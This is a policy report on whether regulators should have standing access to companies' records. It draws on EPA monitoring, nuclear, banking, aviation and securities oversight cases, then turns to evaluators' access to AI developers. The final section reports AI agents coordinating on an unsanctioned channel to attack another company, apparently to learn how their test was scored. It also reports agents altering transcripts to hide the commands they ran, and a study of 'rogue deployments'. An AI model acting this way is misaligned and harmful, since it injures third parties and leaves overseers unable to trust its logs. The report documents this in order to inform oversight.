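That comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, who pick data points that look critical rather than drawing them at random. But 2,964 of the entries were codes explaining why a reading was missing, and even if the auditors had used all 20 choices on those codes, they would have checked fewer than 1% of them. The EPA has since agreed to build a tool that screens the fine-particle data automatically. An AI regulator could easily have every log on its servers and read almost none of them.

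### Anticipation and deterrence

The failure considered so far is an accident that starts on a random date, but a developer that breaks a rule deliberately can choose when to do it. If it knows the date of the annual audit, it can fit a 60-day breach into the rest of the year, which cuts the chance of live detection from 13% to zero. If the audit comes unannounced on a random date, the chance stays at 13%, because the audit is equally likely to fall on any day. Standing access is similarly unpredictable, because the developer knows that the regulator can read any alert but not which ones it will read.

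Random inspection deters a calculating company when the expected fine, meaning the probability of detection times the penalty, exceeds the company's gain from the breach. Detecting a breach afterwards counts as much as detecting it live, because the company pays the penalty either way. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3% would be €600 million. If the chance of detection is 13%, the expected fine is about €80 million, and a breach worth more than that is still profitable. If the developer must keep its records long enough for auditors to find 80% of breaches eventually, the expected fine rises to €480 million. Annual audits can therefore be a decent deterrent even though they rarely catch a breach while it is happening.

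Under California's SB 53, the size of the penalty matters more than the timing of access. The law caps penalties at $1 million per breach, so even certain detection would not deter a single breach worth $2 million to the developer.

This calculation is limited because regulators don't always impose the maximum fine, and companies also care about their reputations and about orders that keep a product off the market. The threat of a fine also can't directly prevent a failure that the developer doesn't know about. It may persuade the developer to look harder for such failures, but it may equally persuade staff to write less down.

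### What companies do when they know the timetable

The best evidence that people exploit a predictable schedule comes from the same air monitors. Many of them run only one day in six, because a technician must collect each filter and daily sampling costs about twice as much. For years the EPA published the calendar in advance. Areas whose readings exceed the legal limit face costly controls on industry and can lose federal highway money, so local governments and factories had a reason to keep the air clean on sampling days.

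*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare particle pollution on days when ground monitors were on with days when they were off. It covered the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and it disappeared when recent pollution was far below the limit.

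A 1.6% difference is small, but Zou's checks make it hard to dismiss. He found no such gap around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants with no legal limit. After 490 monitoring sites closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days when they would have sampled. This suggests that someone had been cutting pollution on sampling days rather than moving it to other days.

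Local governments appear to have helped reduce pollution on sampling days. When the air is likely to be bad, they issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy, and Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day. Local air agencies can see last month's readings promptly and coordinate, while factories seldom get the readings that soon and would struggle to coordinate with one another.

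Sampling every third day instead of every sixth seemed to remove most of the problem, since Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% at those sites, too small to distinguish from zero. But the inspector general later found that, from 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that sampled every third day, and about 4% higher when daily sites were offline. Its analysis of sites that sampled every sixth day was inconclusive. Those estimates deserve less weight than Zou's because the regressions used only one explanatory variable, explained less than 1% of the variation and did not exclude wildfires. The EPA said that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspector general. It nevertheless stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024.

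Zou's result applies most directly to audits that test a system on a known date, because a developer that knows the date could run its strictest safeguards that week. It applies less well to audits of records. An air filter collects no evidence on days when it isn't installed, but a developer's logs should cover every day of the year, so an auditor who arrives in September can read what happened in March. To benefit from knowing the date, the developer would have to delete or alter logs, keep them incomplete, or do the risky work on systems outside the audit's scope.

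Gaps in the records are therefore worth examining. Local agencies choose when to take air monitors offline for maintenance. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) sets out a way to test whether they skip days when they expect bad air, using their own public pollution alerts as evidence of what they expected. In a preliminary analysis in 2022, the EPA's air quality office found more missing data on high-pollution days at 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites, though not across the network as a whole. The inspector general found no case of an agency misusing the codes for missing data. A regulator with access to an AI developer's logs could similarly check whether monitoring was off more often when the riskiest systems were running.

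Companies can also adjust their behaviour if they can see what the regulator sees. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received air readings from the state every five minutes. According to a press report the inspector general cites, the company allegedly used the data to change its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access but withdrew it after an allegation of the same kind. An AI developer that could see which alerts officials opened would likewise soon learn which ones they ignored.

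### Whether random inspections work

Unpredictable inspections seem to improve safety at ordinary workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California that the safety regulator had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Random selection matters because regulators usually inspect places where something has already gone wrong, which makes inspected firms look worse than others. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

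Both groups could have been inspected, so both faced whatever deterrence the threat of inspection created. The 9% is the effect of an actual visit, beyond that threat. The inspector may have made firms fix hazards, or managers may have taken safety more seriously afterwards. The study is therefore evidence that inspections do some good, but it provides little evidence about how the possibility of an inspection affects a company's behavior.

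The result only modestly supports auditing an AI developer's records. A workplace inspector can see a missing guard on a machine and order the owner to replace it, while someone reading incident tickets has to infer the hazard from what an engineer wrote. Injuries are also common enough to count across 818 workplaces. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the worst failures regulators worry about are rare, so nobody could expect a clear answer from the same experiment on them.

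Adding random inspections doesn't always help much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to randomly assign extra inspections, doubling the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. These plants complied only slightly more. The researchers think the extra inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose where to go, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one.

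Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator and the plants behave. In their simulations, inspecting plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as inspecting the same number chosen at random. That ratio depends on the model's assumptions as well as the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling the visits had little effect. They also concluded that the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

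Different baselines can explain the apparent conflict between the two experiments. In California, the researchers compared firms that had been randomly selected for inspection and inspected with firms that had not been selected. In Gujarat, they added inspections to a programme that already visited the worst suspects several times a year, so the extra visits could add less.

This kind of targeting requires some initial information. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a US federal workplace regulator's programme that selects the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, including those with injury rates two to four times the national average. An AI regulator has no comparable injury rate. It also has few companies to choose among, so the harder choice is which systems and records to examine at each one. In the model above,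 targeting raises s for the entries that matter, as screening does. The Gujarat result suggests that this could help more than doubling the number of entries that staff read at random. But a regulator that follows only its suspicions will keep missing failures it has never thought of, and developers may learn what it looks for, so it would be sensible to keep some of the reading random.

### What happens when continuing oversight stops

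All of these studies concern visits or samples. The most useful evidence on continuing oversight comes from a case in which it suddenly lapsed. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies American thrifts, or savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983, the body that supervised thrifts in five states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, which left two field agents for almost 500 thrifts.

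The rules stayed the same, and the reasons for the move were unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare federally chartered thrifts in those states with thrifts elsewhere, before and after the move, and attribute the difference to supervision. The detailed figures here come from their 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, and may differ from those in the published article.

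Thrifts in the district increased their risky property investments, as a share of assets, by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the difference exceeded 7 points. Thrifts held net worth of only about 3.5% of assets on average, so modest losses on the extra loans could have bankrupted many. In early 1986 other districts agreed to send 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the increase in risk stopped. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no similar change. The regional oil economy does not seem to explain the increase either, because thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri.

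The thrifts' reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets relative to other thrifts, but only because of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about one point. A regulator that saw only the filings would have thought the thrifts were getting safer when they were getting riskier, which is a good reason to want access to underlying records as well as a reporting duty.

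The lapse also delayed action against thrifts that were already in trouble. Among thrifts that eventually failed, those in the affected district were about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before failing. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 additional failures and cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion, though they call the calculation naive.

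The main difficulty in applying the study to AI is that it cannot separate the effect of reading records from the effect of acting on them. The thrift system gave these jobs to different people. Examiners went through the books and reported facts, but they could not order corrections or even suggest that a thrift write down a bad loan. Supervisors visited the thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and pressed their boards to fix problems. The people who resigned in 1983 worked on the supervisory side. Examinations also fell by 28%, and many of those that remained were visits of less than a day. So the thrifts lost some of the people who read their records and nearly all of the people who acted on the findings. An embedded evaluator at an AI developer, who can read many internal records but cannot order changes, has a job closer to the examiners' than the supervisors'.

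Thrifts also had unusual opportunities and incentives to take risks, because Congress had recently allowed them into new kinds of lending and deposit insurance gave their customers little reason to worry about the risks. AI developers face different pressures, so the effect would probably differ in size for them, even if its direction is the same.

A risky loan can stay on the books for years, so the staff who arrived in 1986 could still find loans that thrifts had made in 1984. But an AI agent may finish its work in an afternoon, so a regulator that restored oversight two years later would have only the logs, if the developer had kept them.

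## What happened where regulators had standing access?

American regulators with standing access have repeatedly failed to prevent damage even though they had signs of serious trouble. Some never saw the record that mattered, because the company left it out, nobody had created it, or officials didn't read it. Others read it but either didn't understand it or didn't act in time. Standing access directly addresses only the failure to see the record.

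The official reports on these cases show how standing access fails but not how often, because governments write long reports about disasters, not about faults that an inspector noticed and the company fixed the same week.

| Case | What the regulator could read | Main reason it did not prevent the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 2002 | The plant's daily reports of problems | Inspectors did not understand the signs |
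| JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses, 2012 | Regular risk reports, and most other records on request | Reports left out the portfolio, and examiners did not pursue the warnings they received |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Much the same | Supervisors found problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time |
| Boeing door plug, 2024 | Factory records, mostly through audits | Nobody had recorded the faulty work, and the regulator had not dealt with earlier lapses of the same kind |

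### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stations two resident inspectors at each operating plant. The records they read include the plant's corrective action programme, a running list of everything staff have reported as broken or done wrong. This list is nuclear power's closest equivalent to an AI developer's incident tickets.

Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2515 Appendix D, Plant Status* (2026), resident inspectors should screen every item that enters this programme to spot repeated failures and bad trends and to choose some items for a closer look. They can read the entries on a computer or on paper, or attend the plant's daily review meeting. If gathering information on one issue takes more than about half an hour, the inspector should switch to a formal inspection procedure.

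Resident inspectors have to screen problem reports quickly. The NRC budgets 754 hours a year at a single-reactor plant for this screening and all their other routine checks, including control-room logs, plant tours and meetings. A plant typically produces several hundred problem reports a month. At 400 a month, the inspectors would have about nine minutes per report even if they spent all 754 hours reading them.

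In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. This was the industry's most serious safety problem since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid might have lasted another two to thirteen months.

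The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and its symptoms were in records that the NRC could read. Leakage from unidentified sources rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998, mostly because of a faulty valve. After the company repaired the valve in 1999, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, began to clog within days or weeks. In 1999 a laboratory found rust particles on the filters so fine that they had probably come from a very small steam leak.

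The inspectors knew most of this. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a senior resident inspector who typically read the plant's problem reports every day. In April 2000 he learned that workers had found boric acid on the lid, but he neither investigated nor told his supervisor. One report from that month included photographs and described an estimated 15 gallons of deposits, whose red-brown colour meant that steel was corroding. The inspector remembered white crystals and wasn't sure which report he had read. The task force thought that further questions then might have exposed the damage two years earlier.

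The inspectors examined nearly every entry (a high s in the detection model above) but had almost no chance of recognising what the entries meant (a q close to zero). Years of further entries did not help, because the inspectors misread them all in the same way.

The NRC misread the symptoms for several reasons. The leak was far below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, and the company had a plausible explanation for each symptom. Tests had shown that a leaking tube could corrode steel at about four inches a year, even when the leak was too small to measure, but few NRC staff knew of those tests. The resident inspectors' supervisor recorded the symptoms in his logbook many times over about three years, and he said he usually raised such issues at the regional office's daily meeting. But the NRC had no reliable way to pass issues it considered minor to a specialist who might have recognised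 the pattern. It also regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it inspected it less and asked fewer questions.

Some of the records were also wrong. Work orders and later reports said the lid had been cleaned in 2000, but workers had left some of the deposits in place. The company's own quality auditors read the paperwork and praised the cleaning as thorough, without looking at the lid or the videotape of it. While preparing for the NRC's periodic team inspection of the corrective action programme in early 2001, inspectors read summaries of reports about boric acid but did not choose any of those reports for detailed review. Audit access and standing access both failed because nobody thought the deposits were important.

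The discovery came from comparing plants. In 2001, dangerous cracks turned up at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, in the tubes that pass through its reactor lids. The NRC then asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then settled for 16 February. GAO found that the decision lacked credibility. The NRC had used guidance written for a different purpose, barely documented its reasoning, and relied on a flawed risk estimate that was still above the level it generally accepted. So the NRC was slow to act even on a danger it understood, although the lid did not fail during the extra six weeks.

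According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. In 2003 the agency strengthened its rules on how resident inspectors review problem reports. Inspectors should now pay special attention when unidentified leakage rises, particularly above 0.1 gallons a minute. The leak at Davis-Besse would have exceeded that threshold for years. The new threshold is a good fix for a known failure, but it won't help inspectors notice a kind of failure nobody has described yet.

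The NRC changed the programme again in 2026 after Congress told it to make inspections more efficient. It estimates that the changes will cut baseline inspection hours, the minimum that every plant receives, by 38%. The NRC argues that some inspections took a lot of staff time and found very little. Daily screening and the two resident inspectors remain, though the NRC reports that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025.

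NRC made its largest relevant cut to the team inspections of the corrective action programme. Under *Inspection Procedure 71152, Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), a team visited every two years and spent about 250 hours. NRC's 2026 version of the procedure, in force since September, reduces this to between 64 and 81 hours every three years. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by Obadina and Siwy, shows that NRC staff had proposed sending a team only in response to problems, but the Commission insisted on regular visits. The agency now plans more detailed reviews of individual problems between team visits. Including those, the average time for planned reviews of the programme at a single-reactor plant falls by about a third, from 216 to 146 hours a year.

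These changes make the NRC rely more on resident inspectors to recognize which entries matter, which they failed to do at Davis-Besse. But the 2001 team inspection also missed the corrosion, so it isn't clear that more team hours would have helped. It is too early to know what effect the cuts have had.

### Banking

Bank supervisors have some of the broadest standing access of any regulators. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the largest banking groups (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015, *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*). These teams receive internal reports on schedules ranging from daily to quarterly. They also meet the bank's managers regularly and can ask for almost any other document.

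The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at the largest ones. It had about 65 at JPMorgan in 2012, when one of the bank's trading desks in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man responsible the London Whale because the desk's positions were so large.

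According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013), the portfolio had existed since 2006, but the bank's reports to the OCC did not name it until January 2012. Over the next three months it tripled in size, to $157 billion. The examiners could have asked about the portfolio at any time if they had known it existed.

They also made little use of what they did receive. In the first four months of 2012, the office that ran the portfolio breached its risk limits more than 330 times. The bank's routine reports showed some of these breaches, but the OCC did not investigate. In late January the bank adopted a new risk model that halved the office's measured risk and brought it back under one limit, although the positions were no safer. Some monthly reports then stopped arriving, and the OCC did not notice.

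The OCC also failed to act. In 2010 it had told the office to document its investment decisions better, but the head of the office objected and the OCC did not make sure that she complied. When newspapers reported the trades in April 2012, examiners asked the bank about them, accepted its reassurances and considered the matter closed. JPMorgan announced a $2 billion loss in May.

Two of these lapses would be fairly easy to prevent at an AI developer. Software can notify a regulator when a daily or monthly report fails to arrive. A developer could also reduce its alerts by raising the threshold at which its software flags an agent, so a regulator that reads alerts should be able to read every change to the rules that produce them.

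Silicon Valley Bank is a better example of what standing access can achieve, because supervisors found many of its problems more than a year before it failed. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next morning.

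Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, examined his own agency's work in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). In November 2021, supervisors issued six findings about how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits. They criticised its governance in May 2022 and its modelling of interest-rate risk that November. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings on its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks.

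The bank did not change in time despite these findings. In August 2022 supervisors began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have required the bank to correct its problems. They were still working on it when the bank failed seven months later. Supervisory staff told Barr's reviewers that in earlier years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

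Supervisors had also misjudged some of the risk. The bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors issued no finding about this until November 2022. Like JPMorgan, the bank dealt with one breach by changing its model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was while it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, so their warnings were correct but not urgent enough. The thrift study described earlier could not separate the value of reading records from the value of acting on them, but the Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that reading them is worth much less when supervisors don't act on what they find.

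### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a continuing right to inspect Boeing's factories and records, but before 2024 it relied heavily on audits of paperwork. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, known as a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so others could repair rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

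Boeing's procedures required workers to record the removal of any part, but nobody recorded removing the plug. A regulator who read every document about the aircraft would therefore have found no mention of missing bolts. A careful reader might have noticed that the rivet repair required opening the plug but that there was no record of its removal, just as a careful reader might notice that the March alert has no matching incident ticket. An inspector on the factory floor could have asked the workers or looked for the bolts, at least until other parts of the cabin covered them.

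In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is separate from the FAA, attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately in removing parts. It found that the FAA had contributed by failing, in its surveillance and audit planning, to identify the repeated problems with that process and make Boeing correct them. The NTSB recommended that the FAA improve its systems for finding patterns across audits and keep audit and enforcement records for more than five years. Even a regulator that visits often can fail to recognize a repeated lapse if it can't easily look up earlier ones.

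The FAA had already changed its approach. In June 2024 its administrator, Mike Whitaker, told a Senate committee that the agency had been too hands-off and too focused on paperwork audits. Under what he called an "audit plus inspection" model, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its main supplier to watch the work and talk to the people doing it. It also capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month, which gave Boeing a strong financial reason to cooperate. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

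It is hard to say how much the inspectors have achieved, because Boeing revised its training and procedures while the FAA was adding inspectors and limiting production. Any improvement in quality could have come from any of these changes. The accident does show that audits of records can miss work that nobody wrote down.

### Securities

Stock-market regulation provides an unusually direct comparison because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) moved from requesting trading records to receiving nearly all of them. For decades it asked brokers for details of particular trades, on forms known as "blue sheets". Brokers later sent the data electronically, but the SEC still had to know which share and dates to ask about, and it could wait days or weeks for an answer. It then had to combine data from many firms, which did not identify customers consistently.

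The limits of this system became obvious on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. The SEC and the futures markets regulator took almost five months to publish a full account. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020 and must send each day's data by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.

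The Consolidated Audit Trail gives regulators standing access in this report's sense, but its data is a day behind the market, so they can't use it to stop a crash that lasts twenty minutes. They mainly use it to detect misconduct afterward. For example, they can trace who bought shares shortly before a takeover without first writing to dozens of brokers.

SEC staff used the database to study the extraordinary trading in shares of the video-game retailer GameStop in January 2021. They could see how many accounts had traded the shares, which would have been very laborious to work out from blue sheets. Their report came out in October, nine months later. It covered different questions from the 2010 investigation, and the database was still new, so comparing the two timetables isn't a fair test of speed. But even with faster access to the data, the staff still needed months for analysis.

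By 2024 the database cost more than $200 million a year to run, and much of the legal trouble has been about who pays. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the SEC's 2023 funding plan, finding that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass all their costs to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The court did not decide whether the database was lawful.

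Investors raised that question in a separate case filed in Texas in April 2024, arguing among other things that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion is an unreasonable search. This resembles the objection that succeeded in the *Airbnb* case. In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors. That reduced the privacy concern, but investigators must now ask brokers for a suspect's identity, which brings back part of the old request system.

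An AI regulator that wanted a similar feed would also face the problem that developers' alerts and incident tickets have no shared format, and the important part is often a sentence in an engineer's comment. An order to buy 100 shares looks much the same at every broker, so software can search billions of orders. Even so, eight years passed between the SEC's rule and the first reports.

### Remedies for the different failures

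More access would have helped most at JPMorgan, where the portfolio was missing from the reports. It would have helped little at Davis-Besse, where inspectors needed training and a specialist to call, or at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors needed to use their powers sooner. At Boeing, someone needed to watch the work, and the FAA needed to connect its own past findings.

A regulator can reduce the risk of inaction by deciding in advance what will follow from a finding. For example, if a bank has not fixed a serious problem after six months, the rules could stop it from growing until it does. Supervisors would then have to justify delay rather than action. But a fixed rule can punish a company for a minor finding, and supervisors who know this may avoid recording minor findings.

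GAO wanted something similar for nuclear power. It recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant down and better ways to spot early signs of decline. The NRC disagreed with both recommendations. Its position is understandable, since no guidance can cover every fault in a reactor, but without any guidance, officials in 2001 had to negotiate a shutdown date with a company that had a financial interest in a later one.

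### Regulatory capture

Another explanation for inaction is regulatory capture. An examiner who hopes for a well-paid job at the bank may avoid making enemies there. Capture can also come from familiarity, since an inspector who spends years among a company's engineers may come to trust them, adopt their view of which problems are serious, and find it awkward to challenge them.

Standing access probably increases both risks because it involves constant contact. It also gives officials a lot of discretion over what to pursue, which they usually exercise in confidence, so outsiders struggle to tell whether they were too lenient.

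The cases above are consistent with capture but do not prove it. NRC inspectors accepted FirstEnergy's explanations for years, and the OCC accepted JPMorgan's. But the inspectors at Davis-Besse were also short of time and poorly trained in corrosion, which would have produced much the same result.

Banking provides more direct evidence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its bank supervision. *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (Beim, 2009) records that staff described excessive deference to banks. One person told Beim that the capture of examiners had become visible within three weeks. This insider testimony is good evidence that some staff saw a problem, but weak evidence of its size.

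*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measured differences in leniency between federal and state bank regulators. The comparison was possible because they take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable, so both rate the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. More banks failed where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the weight that state regulators gave to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found little sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

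Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that more regulators moved to banks when enforcement was strict. This is more consistent with banks hiring people who understand complicated rules than with banks rewarding lenient examiners, though it does not rule out individual favours. Neither study measures familiarity, which may matter more for inspectors who work at one site for years.

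One way to limit inspectors' familiarity with a firm is to move them to a different one every few years, but the regulator then loses some of their knowledge of the company. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified risks in JPMorgan's trading office well before the London Whale losses and had planned to examine it. The examination never took place, partly because the people who knew about it had left during turnover in the supervisory team in 2011. Giving new inspectors a written list of unfinished work would reduce this loss of knowledge.

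Cooling-off periods address the financial appeal of a job with a supervised company. American law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the agency, from working for a bank they recently examined. A similar rule for AI could make it hard for the regulator to hire, since the few frontier developers employ many of the people with the necessary skills. Higher public salaries would help, as would a narrower ban covering only the company an official had supervised.

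Cross-firm reviews, in which one team examines the same subject at several companies, help regulators understand the companies as well as avoid capture by them. A team that compares ten banks can spot unusual habits that a supervisor who sees only one bank might come to regard as normal. The cracks at Oconee led the NRC to ask about Davis-Besse's tubes. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI regulator could compare all of them on a subject such as how quickly staff investigate alerts.

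After the London Whale losses, the OCC invited a peer review team, including supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, to assess its work. In its 2013 report, the team questioned the practice of keeping examiners on banks' premises, and the OCC responded by expanding rotation and cross-firm comparisons. Having examiners work from another building may weaken their social ties to bank staff without reducing their access to records, as long as the records are electronic.

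A defender of standing access can reply that audits have a capture problem too, especially when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. A related experiment in Gujarat supports this reply. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues studied private auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants. Under the usual system, in which each plant hired its own auditor, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

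The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. An audit of an AI developer's records would be harder to repeat than a measurement at a chimney, since two competent auditors could disagree about whether an engineer should have escalated an alert. But governments could adopt the main reforms without standing access, by having a public body choose the auditor, collect the fee from the developer and check a sample of the work.

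## How much have outsiders been allowed to see inside AI developers?

No regulator has had standing access to a frontier developer's safety records, so the closest evidence comes from private evaluators whom developers invited. In 2026 these evaluators read raw chains of thought, internal code and more than a thousand transcripts from an incident in which AI agents attacked another company. By October, six of them had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. But in every case the developer decided what the evaluators could see and could remove material from what they published.

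METR took part in all four of the main arrangements. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, supplied people for both of those at OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Who took part | How long | What they could read | Who could redact | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, with four developers | 16 February to 16 March | Information the developers supplied, and raw chains of thought from their best internal models | Each developer, for its own non-public information | Any developer, silently, until it approved the use of its information |
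| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Two people from METR and one from Redwood | Six days in three visits, 29 July to 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI, for any non-public information | OpenAI, which invited them back for each later visit |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documentation, with access to some technical staff | OpenAI, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | It had a fixed term and rested on OpenAI's consent |
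| Employee-level access at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Continuing since October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can read | Anthropic, in narrow categories that METR may dispute publicly | It rests on Anthropic's consent |

Only the October arrangement at Anthropic resembles standing access. The others opened for one exercise and closed afterwards, as an audit does.

### What the developers agreed to

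For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

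None of the four companies could veto the public report, whereas METR had needed approval to publish some earlier evaluations. But any company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report doesn't disclose the removal of some details that supported its main claims.

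The investigation at OpenAI began after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and it seems they did so mainly to learn how a program would score their test.

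OpenAI set the scope of METR's report, which covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore say a lot about what the agents did but could not say whether OpenAI responded well. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest.

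The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for anyone who plans to rely on logs, including a regulator.

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers found weaknesses, and OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, which matters because a company's account of its own work can be misleading, as the cleaning records at Davis-Besse were.

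Anthropic's terms gave outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all of its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead read that information and publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. The six METR researchers have office space and company laptops. UA.News reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

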